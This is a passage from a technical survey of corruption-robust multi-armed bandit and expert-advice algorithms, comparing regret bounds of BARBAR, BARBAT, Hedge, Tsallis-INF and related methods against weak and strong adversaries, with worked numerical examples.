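The effect of corruption fades because each epoch starts its averages afresh. An old error survives only through the numbers of pulls. Suppose that false rewards made an arm's estimated gap D_i too large. The arm then gets fewer pulls in the next epoch, and its next average is less precise, but the random error is still at most D_i/16. The next estimate also depends on the best arm's average, and together these effects pass on at most an eighth of the old error. Meanwhile the largest possible number of pulls of an arm grows fourfold.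 The regret that a unit of corruption can cause through one arm therefore falls by half with each later epoch, and the sum over all later epochs is a constant. Over K arms, the regret is at most

O(K·C∞ + Σ_i (ln T/Δ_i)·ln(K ln T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The benefit of the additive form shows in an example with ten arms and a million rounds, where every worse arm has a gap of √(K/T), about 0.003. This is the hardest case without corruption, and even the best algorithms have regret of order √(KT), about 3,160. Ignoring constants and logarithms, BARBAR's bound stays at this order until C∞ reaches √(T/K), about 316, while the bound for the multi-layer race is already ten times larger when C∞ is 1.

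BARBAR's constants are less favourable. In the two-arm example λ is 1024 × 10.37, or about 10,600. Both estimated gaps start at 1, so the first epoch takes about 21,000 pulls, half of them on the worse arm, and adds about 4,200 to the loss. Plain arm elimination loses 198 over the whole million rounds. If the averages match the true means, BARBAR's estimated gap for the worse arm is still too small to help in the second epoch, and the total loss without corruption is about 77,000. Over a billion rounds it would be about 225,000, so the logarithmic growth shows only at long horizons. The factor 1024 comes from the proof, which needs random errors below D_i/16. A smaller factor would reduce the loss, but the theorem would no longer apply.

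The long first epoch makes the simple attack harmless. An adversary that sets the better arm's reward to zero until it has used 300 units of corruption lowers that arm's average in the first epoch by about 0.014.

### Why regret of order C∞ is unavoidable

The coin-tossing adversary of Gupta et al. forces every algorithm to have an expected clean regret of about C∞. No such lower bound can hold for every algorithm when regret is measured on the corrupted rewards, because Exp3 keeps that regret near √T. Lykouris et al. show that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data cannot keep its regret on corrupted rewards that low.

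The proof adapts an argument by Auer and Chiang for fully adversarial rewards. It uses two arms that pay 0 or 1, with means ½ − Δ and ½. An algorithm whose pseudo-regret is at most c ln T/Δ plays the first arm at most c ln T/Δ² times on average. The proof divides the rounds between T^¼ and T^¾ into stretches, each ending at three times the round where it began. There are on the order of ln T stretches, so in at least one of them, from round B to round 3B, the algorithm plays the first arm only a constant number of times on average.

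The adversary chooses a different problem, in which the first arm is better, with mean ½ + Δ. For the first B rounds it corrupts that arm so that its mean appears to be ½ − Δ, and then it stops. The learner has seen nothing unusual up to that point. With constant probability, it then plays the first arm so rarely between rounds B and 3B that it does not notice the change, and it loses about 2ΔB in those rounds. Its preferred arm did have higher corrupted rewards during the first B rounds, which offsets at most about ΔB of this loss. The net regret is of order ΔB, and the total corruption is at most B. For a fixed gap, the regret is therefore of order C∞.

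The "constant probability" can be extremely small. For c = 1 and Δ = 1/6, the proof guarantees a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁸. The theorem establishes how regret must grow as T tends to infinity but, unlike the coin-tossing bound, gives no useful figure for a million rounds.

Lykouris et al. extend the result to algorithms that lose slightly more on clean data. If the pseudo-regret on clean data is of order (ln T)^(1+α) with α below 1, the worst-case expected regret, counting runs with negative regret as zero, still grows almost linearly with the budget. BARBAR falls just outside this class because its expected regret has a factor of about (ln T)². The theorem does not rule out a better bound on pseudo-regret, and the regularized algorithms in the next section achieve one.

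### Removing the number of arms

The lower bounds are of order C∞, while BARBAR's upper bound has K·C∞. Gupta et al. left open whether the factor K was necessary, but showed that BARBAR cannot avoid it. Suppose that one of ten arms always pays 1 and the others always pay 0. On clean data, BARBAR soon plays the good arm almost all the time. The adversary then reports the good arm's reward as 0 throughout one epoch. All ten arms now look equally good, so in the next epoch BARBAR gives each of them four times as many pulls as the good arm had before. This makes the next epoch 40 times as long as the corrupted one, and the added length causes 36 units of regret for each unit of corruption.

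They also found several special cases in which the factor disappears, including corruption confined to an initial stretch of unknown length. The learner can then run plain arm elimination and restart it from scratch at rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the two-arm example the attack covers the first 634 rounds, so everything after the restart at round 1,024 is clean, and the total loss is below 2,400. This method fails if the adversary can choose when to attack. It could wait for the last restart, at round 524,288, and cause a loss of about 190,000 with the same 285 units of corruption.

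Liu, Li and Li (2021), in *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, solved the general case. Their algorithm fixes the length of every epoch in advance, in proportion to K, so the adversary cannot change it. It divides arms into active and deactivated sets. Each deactivated arm is played with a small probability that falls from epoch to epoch, and the active arms share the remaining probability equally. After each epoch, a deactivated arm becomes a candidate for return if its new average reward is close to that of the best active arm. The candidate must then pass the same test as the active arms, so an adversary can bring back a bad arm only by making it look nearly as good as the best. Without corruption, no deactivated arm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ.

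The regret is at most of order C∞ plus K ln T·ln(K ln T/δ)/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. The second term can be much larger than BARBAR's, because it grows with K/Δ_min instead of the sum of 1/Δ_i. With ten arms, one gap of 0.01 and eight gaps of 0.5, the sum is 116 and K/Δ_min is 1,000.

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) modifies BARBAR to get BARBAT, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse, Best Arm gets Trust". Epoch m always has about Kλ_m·4^(m−1) rounds, where λ_m is a slowly growing version of λ. Every arm except the apparent best still gets λ_m/D_i² pulls, and the apparent best arm gets all the remaining rounds. In the ten-arm example, the good arm now gets ten times as many rounds in the epoch under attack, so the attack needs ten times as much corruption. The next epoch is still only a little over four times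 as long, and each unit of corruption causes about 4 units of regret instead of 36.

Giving the spare rounds to the apparent best arm is costly if that arm is in fact a worse one. Hu and Chen show that without heavy corruption this can happen only in roughly the first log₂(8/Δ_min) epochs. They also let the permitted failure probability shrink as epochs grow, so that the expected loss from a failed epoch stays below 1. According to their account, Ghaffari and co-authors had independently fixed the epoch lengths in 2024, but with one failure probability for all epochs, and so kept the term K(ln T)²/Δ_min. BARBAT's expected regret is at most of order

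C∞ + Σ_i ln T·ln(KT)/Δ_i + K·ln(1/Δ_min)·ln(K/Δ_min)/Δ_min.

The last term still contains K/Δ_min but does not grow with T. The algorithm does not need to know T either. Its bound differs by one factor of ln T from that of Tsallis-INF, a regularized algorithm that the next section covers. Hu and Chen bound the expected regret, whereas the 2021 bound of Liu and colleagues also holds with high probability in each run.

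Lykouris, Gupta and their co-authors support their algorithms with proofs and report no simulations. The last column of the table therefore shows what the published constants give for the two-arm example without corruption, assuming every average matches the true mean.

| Algorithm | Must know the budget? | Corruption term in the regret bound | Loss in a million clean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active arm elimination | no | no guarantee | 198 |
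| Widened intervals, C∞ = 300 | yes | K·C∞ | 1,060 |
| Multi-layer race | no | K·C∞·Σ 1/Δ_i, times logarithms | 3,300 |
| BARBAR | no | K·C∞ | 77,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | no | C∞ | 57,000 |
| BARBAT | no | C∞ | 32,000 |

Choosing arms by coin toss would lose 200,000. At this horizon, BARBAR and its two successors lose far more on clean data than the other three algorithms, and a learner with a reliable limit of 300 units on the corruption would do best to widen its intervals. The two successors, whose corruption term is only C∞, are worth the extra loss on clean data when the horizon is much longer or when nobody can put a limit on the corruption.

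Fixed epoch lengths also help when several agents learn together. Liu, Li and Li designed their algorithm for V agents who face the same arms and pool their observations. Its total regret is of order V·C∞ plus the gap term. Hu and Chen's version splits each epoch among the agents, who all use the same probabilities and broadcast their totals only when the epoch ends. This reduces the corruption term in the total regret to C∞, or C∞/V per agent.

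Hu and Chen treat batched feedback in a similar way, as in a clinical trial where doctors see results only after a whole group of patients has finished. With few batches, a burst of false results misleads the learner for a long time, so their bound multiplies C∞ by T^(1/(M+3)) for T rounds and M batches. Over a million rounds, this factor is 10 with three batches and about 3 with ten.

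## Regularized algorithms with decreasing step sizes, for experts and bandits

BARBAR and the other repairs of arm elimination track which arms have failed and set how often to retry them. The algorithms in this section instead compute each action's probability in every round from the actions' total past losses, using a step size that decreases over time. They do not require the budget, the gaps or the horizon as inputs, and a budget of C∞ adds only a term of order √C∞ to their regret on the corrupted losses. The papers use losses instead of rewards, so the best action is the one with the lowest mean loss. All the bounds below are for pseudo-regret against a weak adversary.

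### Hedge

Hedge, the randomized form of weighted majority, follows expert i in round t with probability proportional to

exp(−η_t L_i),

where L_i is the expert's total loss so far and η_t is the step size. Ito analyses the schedule η_t = √(8 ln N/t) for N experts. With 100 experts, the step size is 0.61 in round 100 and 0.061 in round 10,000. If one expert trails another by 10 units, Hedge is about 430 times less likely to follow it in round 100, but only 1.8 times less likely in round 10,000. The step size shrinks because luck drives equally good experts further apart as the rounds add up. If their losses are coin tosses, the typical distance is about 7 units after 100 rounds and about 70 after 10,000.

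Hedge's probabilities also minimize the expected past loss minus H/η_t, where H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how evenly it is spread. Algorithms of this form are called follow-the-regularized-leader. As η_t shrinks, the weight on entropy, 1/η_t, grows like √t, but the difference between a good and a bad expert's total loss grows like t, so the good expert eventually gets nearly all the probability.

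For any sequence of losses, this schedule keeps the regret below √(2T ln N) plus a small constant. With 100 experts and a million rounds, this bound is about 3,040. Mourtada and Gaïffas proved in 2019 that if the losses are drawn from fixed distributions and the best expert beats every other by at least Δ on average, the regret is of order (log N)/Δ and does not grow with T. A bandit learner's regret must still grow like log T in this setting, because it has to keep choosing bad arms to observe their losses, while an expert learner sees every expert's loss in each round.

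Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020) proved in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* that Hedge with step size √(ln N/t) has clean regret at most of order log N/Δ + C∞. Corruption therefore does not do lasting damage, as it would if it kept the probabilities from settling on the best expert long after the false losses had stopped.

### The self-bounding argument

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, gave a short argument for corrupted bandits, which Ito applied to experts. Let p_t be the probability that the learner assigns in round t to the expert that is best on honest data. Let Q be the expected sum of 1 − p_t over all rounds, which is the expected number of rounds in which the learner follows any other expert. The argument bounds the regret R above and below in terms of Q.

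The upper bound is simplest for a version of Hedge that sets its step size by the variance v_t, the variance of the loss in round t when the learner draws an expert from its own distribution. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz showed in 2007 that if η_t is of order √(ln N/(v_1 + … + v_{t−1})), the regret on any losses is at most

4√(ln N · Σ_t v_t) + 2 ln N + ½.

A variance never exceeds the mean squared distance from a fixed point. If we take the best expert's loss as that point, the best expert contributes zero, and every other expert contributes at most its own probability. So v_t is at most 1 − p_t, and

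R ≤ √(AQ) + B, with A = 16 ln N and B = 2 ln N + ½.

For the lower bound, suppose first that the data are honest. Each round with a wrong expert then costs at least Δ on average, so R is at least ΔQ. An adversary who changes losses by at most c_t in round t can shift the difference between two experts by at most 2c_t. On the corrupted losses we therefore have

R ≥ ΔQ − 2C∞.

Without corruption, these two inequalities are enough to bound the regret. Ignoring the small B, they imply ΔQ ≤ √(AQ), so Q is at most A/Δ² and R is at most A/Δ. The learner cannot follow wrong experts often, because its regret is at least linear in Q while the upper bound grows only like √Q.

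With corruption, we introduce a free parameter λ > 0 and write R as (1 + λ)R − λR. Using the upper bound for the first part and the lower bound for the second gives

R ≤ (1 + λ)(√(AQ) + B) − λ(ΔQ − 2C∞).

As a function of √Q, the expression (1 + λ)√(AQ) − λΔQ is a parabola that opens downwards, and its highest value is (1 + λ)²A/(4λΔ). Whatever Q may be,

R ≤ (1 + λ)²A/(4λΔ) + (1 + λ)B + 2λC∞.

The algorithm never uses λ, so we can choose it after the fact. A small λ shrinks the corruption term but inflates the first one. The best choice gives

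R ≤ A/Δ + B + √(A(B + 2C∞)/Δ).

Ito's general theorem has an extra 2 in the denominator under the root that does not follow from the algebra, but his corollary for this algorithm has the right constant. Up to constants, the result has the form R₀ + √(C∞·R₀), where R₀ is the corruption-free bound, here about A/Δ.

### A hundred experts and a budget of 1,000

Suppose N = 100, Δ = 0.1 and C∞ = 1,000. Then A/Δ is about 737, the best λ is 0.29, and the bound is about 1,960.

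For the simpler schedule √(8 ln N/t), the upper bound has a sum of (1 − p_t)/√t in place of the square root of Q, and the same argument needs more care. Ito obtains

33 + 100 ln N/Δ + 10√(C ln N/Δ),

where C is the constant that the lower bound subtracts, or 2C∞. In the example this comes to 7,670. The worst-case bound √(2T ln N) is smaller than that until about 6.4 million rounds, so for shorter runs the theorem adds nothing to what was already known. If the adversary only raises the best expert's losses, it can narrow the gap by no more than C∞ in total, and the two figures fall to about 6,780 and 5 million.

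| Hedge with N = 100 and Δ = 0.1 | Bound without corruption | C∞ = 1,000, corrupted losses | C∞ = 1,000, clean losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size Δ/2 (needs to know Δ) | 184 | 2,180 | 4,180 |
| Step size set by the variance | 830 | 1,960 | 3,960 |
| Step size √(8 ln N/t) | 4,640 | 7,670 | 9,670 |
| Same step size, any losses, a million rounds | 3,040 | 3,040 | 5,040 |

The first row follows from a warm-up proof by Amir and colleagues. The constants in their main proof, which covers decreasing steps, would put the clean figure at about 112,000. These figures are upper bounds from the proofs and a poor guide to typical runs. If every expert's total loss followed its mean, Hedge with step size √(8 ln N/t) would lose only about 7 units before it settled on the best expert.

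### Why one paper has C∞ and another its square root

The bounds log N/Δ + C∞ and log N/Δ + √(C∞ log N/Δ) are both tight. They differ because Amir et al. measure regret on the clean losses, while Ito measures it on the corrupted ones.

The coin-tossing adversary of Gupta and colleagues forces a regret term of order C∞ on the clean losses, even when the learner sees every loss. Amir and colleagues use a simpler adversary, who hides the better expert by reporting a loss of zero for both. Those rounds add no regret on the corrupted losses, because the two experts appear equally good.

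The square-root bound is stronger. The scores differ by at most 2C∞, and √(C∞ log N/Δ) is at most the average of C∞ and log N/Δ, so the bound on corrupted losses implies the one on clean losses up to constants. Conversely, the bound on clean losses implies only log N/Δ + C∞ for corrupted losses. The difference matters when the budget is large. With C∞ = 100,000 in the example above, the variance-based Hedge is guaranteed to stay within about 12,900 of the best expert on the corrupted losses, but only within about 213,000 on the clean losses.

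According to Ito, the square root is also the first theoretical evidence that Hedge withstands corruption better than the naive rule of always following the expert with the lowest total loss. In each of C∞ rounds, an adversary can give the current leader a loss of 1 and the other experts a loss of 0. With two experts, the naive rule then loses C∞ and the better expert loses at most about C∞/2, so the regret on corrupted losses is at least of order C∞.

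Ito also proves that no algorithm can improve on the square root by more than a constant factor. In his construction, the adversary narrows the gap instead of reversing it. With N = 100, Δ = 0.1 and a budget of 1,000, it makes the gap look like 0.021 for the first 10,000 rounds, which uses about 785 units. With a gap this small, finding the best of 100 experts takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. The learner loses on the order of 0.021 in each of them, or about 215 in total, which matches √(C∞ ln N/Δ). The constant in the proof is 1/256, so the guaranteed lower bound on the loss is less than 1 in this example, and the theorem establishes only the rate of growth. This attack is harder to notice than the reversed rewards that defeat arm elimination, because the true best expert remains the best throughout.

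### Tsallis-INF

With bandit feedback, a regularized algorithm has to estimate the losses of the arms it did not play. The standard estimate divides the observed loss by the probability of playing that arm and sets the estimates for all other arms to zero. It is correct on average as long as the loss does not depend on which arm the learner drew, so the guarantees hold only against a weak adversary.

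Exp3 feeds these estimates into exponential weights. Tsallis-INF, by Zimmert and Seldin, uses a different penalty. It picks the distribution w that minimizes the total estimated loss minus (4/η_t)Σ√w_i, which is a form of Tsallis entropy, with η_t = 2/√t. The solution is

w_i = 4/(η_t(L̂_i − x))²,

where L̂_i is the estimated total loss of arm i, and x is a single number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A few steps of Newton's method find x.

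The inverse square gives the right amount of exploration. Once the best arm has most of the probability, an arm with gap Δ_i has an estimated loss about Δ_i·t higher than the best arm's, and the formula gives it a probability of about 1/(Δ_i²t). Over T rounds, this adds up to about ln T/Δ_i² pulls and a regret of about ln T/Δ_i, the best possible order. Exploring more would add too much regret, and exploring less would make the learner too likely to settle on the wrong arm. In the two-arm example, with a gap of 0.4, the worse arm gets a probability of about 0.6 per cent in round 1,000.

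Exp3 and Tsallis-INF belong to a family of algorithms with a parameter α, where α = 1 gives the entropy penalty of Exp3 and α = ½ gives the square-root penalty of Tsallis-INF. Zimmert and Seldin show that for any value other than ½, the penalty that suits stochastic losses depends on the gaps, which the learner doesn't know.

The proof that Tsallis-INF withstands corruption follows the same steps as for Hedge. Regret has two sources, the instability of moving when a new estimate arrives and the price of the penalty that keeps the distribution spread out. A larger step size raises the first and lowers the second, and steps of order 1/√t balance them. Both then come to a sum of √(w_i/t) over rounds and arms. After some work to remove the best arm i* from the sum, the regret is at most

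R ≤ b·Σ_t Σ_{i≠i*} √(w_{t,i}/t) + D,

where b is a small constant and D is a smaller term. The lower bound on regret is now the sum of Δ_i·w_{t,i} over rounds and wrong arms, minus 2C∞. Combining the two with λ as before, each arm in each round contributes

(1 + λ)b√(w/t) − λΔ_i·w ≤ (1 + λ)²b²/(4λΔ_i·t),

and the sum of 1/t over T rounds gives the logarithm. The pseudo-regret on corrupted losses is therefore at most of order

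Σ_i ln T/Δ_i + √(C∞·Σ_i ln T/Δ_i).

On clean losses this becomes the same logarithmic sum plus C∞, without the factor K in BARBAR's bound.

The theorem's explicit constants are small. In the two-arm example (gap 0.4, a million rounds), it bounds Tsallis-INF's pseudo-regret without corruption by about 235. Arm elimination has a regret of 198 when every average equals its mean, and BARBAR has a regret of 77,000. With C∞ = 300, Tsallis-INF's regret is at most about 705 on the corrupted losses and 1,305 on the clean losses. Arm elimination with widened intervals can have a regret of 2,650 with the same corruption budget, which it must know.

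Zimmert and Seldin also analyse a lower-variance estimate, which subtracts ½ from the loss before dividing by the probability and adds it back afterwards. It reduces the coefficient of ln T/Δ_i from 4 to 1, which is within a factor of 2 of the best possible when mean losses are near ½. It also adds a term of 28K ln T to the bound, so it improves the bound when gaps are small but raises it from 235 to about 850 in the two-arm example.

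For bandits, Ito's lower bound is of order K/Δ + √(C∞K/Δ), as long as that is below √(KT). The upper bound has an additional factor ln T in both terms. He conjectures that the upper bound is tight for algorithms that do reasonably well on every stochastic problem.

### Best of both worlds

Setting λ = 0 in the argument for Tsallis-INF removes the lower bound on regret, and with it any assumption about the losses. The square roots of the probabilities add up to at most √(K − 1) and the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T, so the regret is of order √(KT) on any losses. The same algorithm, with the same step sizes, therefore has logarithmic regret on stochastic losses and the best possible order on adversarial ones. As the corruption budget grows, the guarantee changes smoothly from the stochastic bound to the adversarial one.

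The earlier best-of-both-worlds algorithms of Bubeck and Slivkins in 2012, and later of Auer and Chiang, begin as if the losses were stochastic, test that assumption as they run, and switch permanently to an adversarial algorithm if the test fails. Slight corruption may trigger the switch early, after which the regret is of order √T for the rest of the run. Other researchers started from an adversarial algorithm and added exploration to estimate the gaps. At the ideal exploration rate, the random error in these estimates is about as large as the gap itself, and the extra exploration raised the stochastic regret to order (log T)³, later reduced to (log T)². The self-bounding argument does not require estimating the gaps.

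Zimmert and Seldin cite a limit on this guarantee from Auer and Chiang, who show that no algorithm with optimal pseudo-regret on stochastic losses can also have optimal regret on adversarial losses with high probability. Good runs can offset bad ones in pseudo-regret, so Tsallis-INF's √C∞ term does not contradict Lykouris and colleagues' lower bound of order C∞. An operator who will run the system only once may prefer the high-probability bounds of the previous section.

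The proof also assumes that a single arm is best before corruption, because the analysis could remove only one arm from the upper bound. The paper's experiments suggested that ties do not hurt performance, and Ito reports that he has since proved similar bounds for any number of tied arms.

The experiments in the Tsallis-INF paper compare it, with the reduced-variance estimates, against five other algorithms:

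- UCB1, the standard upper-confidence-bound method;
- Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far;
- Exp3;
- Exp3++, which adds exploration to Exp3;
- Broad, a regularized algorithm by Wei and Luo with a logarithmic penalty.

One set of tests used stochastic losses with means near ½. Thompson sampling did slightly better than Tsallis-INF, and the other four algorithms did significantly worse. The second set kept the gaps between arms fixed but let the mean losses of all arms rise and fall together. The best arm therefore never changes, and the self-bounding argument applies with no corruption term. Tsallis-INF significantly outperformed all five other algorithms. The regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling grew almost linearly with time, which the authors believe was the first evidence that Thompson sampling fails on adversarial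 data. Both methods compare averages from different rounds, so an arm played mostly when losses were high looks worse than it is. These tests are only indirectly relevant to corruption, since the adversary never changes the gaps.

How the regret of Tsallis-INF grows is still open in the contaminated setting defined by Seldin and Slivkins. The adversary in this setting may falsify a constant fraction of the observations, small enough that every gap keeps at least half its size. Exp3++ has regret of order (log T)³ or better here. The corruption budget grows in proportion to T, so the bound for Tsallis-INF is of order √T. Zimmert and Seldin withdrew an earlier claim of logarithmic regret in this setting because the analysis was wrong.

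### Why mirror descent recovers more slowly

Online mirror descent is the other standard way to build regularized algorithms, and online gradient descent is its best-known example. With a fixed step size and entropy as the penalty, mirror descent produces the same probabilities as follow-the-regularized-leader. With a decreasing step size, the two differ only in how they weight past losses. Follow-the-regularized-leader multiplies the sum of past losses by the current step size, so every past round counts equally. Mirror descent multiplies each loss by the step size of the round in which it arrived, so early losses always count more than later ones.

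An adversary who attacks early can exploit this. Amir and colleagues consider two experts with mean losses ½(1 − Δ) and ½(1 + Δ), and an adversary who reports a loss of 1 for the better expert and 0 for the worse one in the first k rounds. With k = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, the better expert is 1,000 units behind when the attack ends. It then gains 0.1 per round on average and catches up around round 11,000, by which time Hedge has a regret of about 1,100 on the clean losses. Under mirror descent with steps proportional to 1/√t, the corrupted rounds have a total weight of about 63, and the later rounds do not outweigh them until about round 121,000. The regret is then about 12,100.

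In general, Hedge loses on the order of C∞ to this attack, while mirror descent loses on the order of C∞/Δ, unless its steps are so large that another term dominates. On uncorrupted data, mirror descent's bound is worse only by logarithmic factors, so testing without corruption would not expose this weakness.

Amir and colleagues also simulated the attack on two experts with coin-toss losses and gaps of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.4. Mirror descent had lower regret than Hedge without corruption, but Hedge did much better with corruption, where the regret of mirror descent grew in inverse proportion to the gap, as expected from the theory. Tsallis-INF has the more robust form because its update applies the current step size to the sum of all past estimates, although Zimmert and Seldin describe it as a form of mirror descent.

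### Smaller logarithms and smaller variances

The analysis of Tsallis-INF above bounds every arm in every round separately, without using the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. In *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, Masoudian and Seldin (2021) kept that constraint and chose λ jointly with the probabilities instead of afterwards, leaving the algorithm unchanged. If S is the sum of 1/Δ_i over the wrong arms, the factor ln T in the corruption-free term becomes ln((K − 1)T/S²), and the one under the square root becomes ln((K − 1)T/(C∞S)), with neither falling below 1.

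The first change matters when gaps are small. With ten arms, a million rounds and every gap equal to √(K/T), S is about 2,850 and the new logarithm is about 0.1, so the factor is 1 instead of 13.8. The leading term falls from about 39,000 to about 2,850, close to the √(KT) regret that any algorithm must incur on the hardest problems. The second change matters when the budget is nearly proportional to T. For corruption of order T/log T and fixed gaps, it improves the bound by a factor of √(ln T/ln ln T), which is about 2.3 for a million rounds. Masoudian and Seldin's result applies to any algorithm whose regret is at most a constant times the sum of √(w_{t,i}/t), so it also covers later algorithms of the same type, including some for reinforcement learning.

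Tsallis-INF's regret depends on 1/Δ_i even if an arm's loss hardly varies, although a learner can tell two nearly constant losses apart after a few pulls. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) replaces 1/Δ_i with roughly σ_i²/Δ_i, where σ_i² is the variance of arm i's loss. Its algorithm predicts each arm's next loss and sets its step sizes from the past prediction errors. When losses are steady, these errors are small, so the steps stay large and the algorithm commits to an arm sooner. An additional penalty on the probability of not playing an arm keeps the best arm's variance out of the bound.

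For example, suppose that people click on one advertisement 2 per cent of the time and on another 1 per cent of the time, so the gap is 0.01 and the variance of the worse arm is 0.0099. For large T, the regret bound of Ito and colleagues is about 9.2 ln T, compared with 156 ln T for Tsallis-INF with reduced-variance estimates. Over a million rounds, these leading terms are about 130 and 2,150. The corruption term, which is of order √(C∞·R₀), also shrinks because R₀ is smaller. However, the regret bound for adversarial losses grows by a factor of order √(ln T) in the worst case, though the bound is smaller when the best arm's total loss is close to 0 or T. The proof requires a unique best arm.

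### An expert that lies in every round

The budget C∞ can be a poor measure of corruption when a single source is corrupt throughout. If an adversary controls one of 100 forecasters for a million rounds, C∞ may be close to a million, and a bound that contains it is vacuous.

If the learner acts on the false forecasts, as when an investor follows a dishonest adviser, the corrupted losses are the real ones and Hedge is safe. The lower bound in the self-bounding argument then holds with nothing to subtract. An adviser that always forecasts badly does no more harm than an honest but incompetent one, since its lies only widen its gap to the best expert. To do damage, a dishonest adviser has to perform about as well as the best honest one, and then following it adds little to the learner's loss. If its loss per round stays within about 1/√T of the best expert's, and the learner cannot tell in time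 which of the two is better, it can cause regret on the order of √T. The regret can never exceed √(2T ln N), which is about 3,040 here, or 0.3 per cent of the rounds.

If the adversary falsifies only the record of the forecaster's losses, no algorithm can help unless it has another source of information about the forecaster's true losses. Suppose the forecaster loses 1 in every round, the record shows 0, and the best honest expert loses 0.4 on average. Hedge soon follows the forecaster almost all the time and loses about 600,000 more than that expert over the million rounds. A perfect forecaster would have produced the same record, so the learner cannot detect the falsification from the record alone.

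## Bandits when the adversary sees the chosen arm

The guarantees in the last two sections assume a weak adversary, who fixes the false rewards before the learner draws its arm. A strong adversary sees which arm was drawn before choosing the false rewards. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili et al., 2020) gives the example of routing traffic through a network, where an attacker can detect which path carries the packets and flood only that path with dummy traffic.

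### How a strong adversary gets around randomness

The multi-layer race protects its slow layers by hiding from the adversary which rounds they play. In the two-arm example (means 0.9 and 0.5, a million rounds), a layer drops the better arm after about 548 false zeros from it. Layer 9 plays one round in 512 and divides its rounds between the arms, so a weak adversary must zero the better arm for about 561,000 rounds to make the layer drop it, which takes about 505,000 units of corruption.

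A strong adversary zeroes the better arm's reward only when the learner plays that arm, which takes about 493 units of corruption for each layer that makes 548 such pulls. Nine layers are fast enough to do so in a million rounds, and zeroing the few pulls that slower layers make takes another 880 units. The adversary uses about 5,300 units in total to keep the learner on the worse arm in 99.4 per cent of the rounds, and the regret is about 398,000.

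BARBAR and the regularized algorithms also assume that the adversary cannot see the chosen arm before corrupting the reward. Their guarantees do not carry over to a strong adversary, who can wait to corrupt rewards until the learner draws a rarely played arm.

### Why regret of order KC is unavoidable

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound that Wang and colleagues restate for K separate arms. In their version, an adversary can force any algorithm into regret of order KC, even if the algorithm knows C.

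Suppose that one arm always pays ε and the others always pay 0. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the adversary reports 0, which uses ε of its budget. It can do this C/ε times, and until then the learner sees only zeros, whichever arm is the good one. In the first KC/(2ε) rounds, the learner cannot play more than half the arms over C/ε times each. If the good arm is one of the other arms, the learner has spent at least (K/2 − 1)C/ε rounds on worthless arms and lost

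(K/2 − 1)C.

With ten arms, C = 300 and ε = 0.4, the adversary can hide the good arm for 750 pulls. The learner loses at least 1,200 in the first 3,750 rounds. Randomizing the choice of arm does not help much, because a good arm picked at random in advance is among the neglected ones with probability at least one half. (For two arms the formula gives zero, and the coin-tossing bound of order C applies instead.)

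A weak adversary could not do this with the same budget, because it would have to set the good arm's reward to zero in every round, whether or not the learner plays that arm. Its budget would run out after C/ε rounds, and by then the learner could have lost at most C.

### Known budget: wider intervals are enough

Successive elimination with widened intervals, which adds C/n to the half-width after n pulls, works against a strong adversary without any change. The extra width already allows for the whole budget falling on one arm's observations, and the proof never uses the order of moves. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order

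Σ_i log T/Δ_i + KC.

The lower bound shows that the factor K is necessary against a strong adversary, but Hu and Chen's BARBAT, which doesn't need to know the budget, avoids it against a weak one.

The term log T/Δ_i is uninformative when the gaps are tiny, so Wang's group stops eliminating arms early and plays the surviving arms in turn until the end. An arm that survives about log T/ε² + C/ε pulls probably has a gap of order ε or less, so playing it adds at most about ε regret per round. Setting ε to √(K log T/T) gives a regret of order √(KT log T) + KC, whatever the gaps are.

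Stopping after T/K pulls per arm instead gives a bound of √(KT(log T + C)). This grows only as the square root of C, but when KC is below T it is never smaller than the earlier bound, up to logarithms. With ten arms, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the earlier bound is about 13,000 and this one is about 100,000, ignoring logarithms. This bound becomes useful when the learner does not know C.

### Unknown budget: guesses that shrink

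An algorithm that does not know C must trade off its regret on clean data against its regret on corrupted data. If its regret without corruption is R, a strong adversary with a budget of order R can make its regret linear in T, because the algorithm tries an apparently bad arm so rarely that this budget is enough to falsify the reward every time. An algorithm with clean regret of order √T therefore cannot have an additive corruption term smaller than order C².

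The simplest response is to widen the intervals for a fixed guess of √(T/K), which is 316 for ten arms and a million rounds. The regret is then of order √(KT) if C is below the guess, and possibly linear if C is above it. Wang and colleagues make the failure gradual with phased elimination:

1. Phase h lasts K·2^h rounds. The learner divides them equally among the surviving arms and starts their averages afresh.
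2. The learner assumes a budget of √(T/K), or 2^(H−h−1) if that is smaller, where H is log₂T rounded up, minus 1.
3. At the end of the phase it drops every arm that trails the leader by more than two half-widths, computed with the assumed budget.

In the example, the assumed budget is 316 through phase 9. It is 256 in phase 10 and halves each phase after that, reaching 4 in phase 16, during which the game ends.

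Suppose C is 100. Through phase 11 the guess is at least C, so the best arm very probably survives. Phase 12 assumes 64 and has 40,960 rounds, or 4,096 per arm if all ten arms remain. An adversary who uses all 100 units of corruption in that phase may get the best arm dropped. Because the intervals allow for 64 of those units, this can happen only if an arm within 2 × 36/4,096, or 0.018, of the best one survives. Playing that arm for the remaining 918,000 rounds adds at most about 16,000 to the regret.

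In general, the guess falls below C about log₂C phases before the end, so the remaining rounds outnumber that phase by a factor of about C. If the phase has L rounds, the surviving arm can be worse than the best by up to about 2KC/L. Over C·L rounds that adds up to order KC², and the full bound is of order

√(KT) + KC²,

up to logarithms, with high probability. The method follows one that Bogunovic and colleagues developed for linear rewards. Their bound, applied to K separate arms, would have K²C² as its last term for general C.

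### Unknown budget: choosing among several guesses

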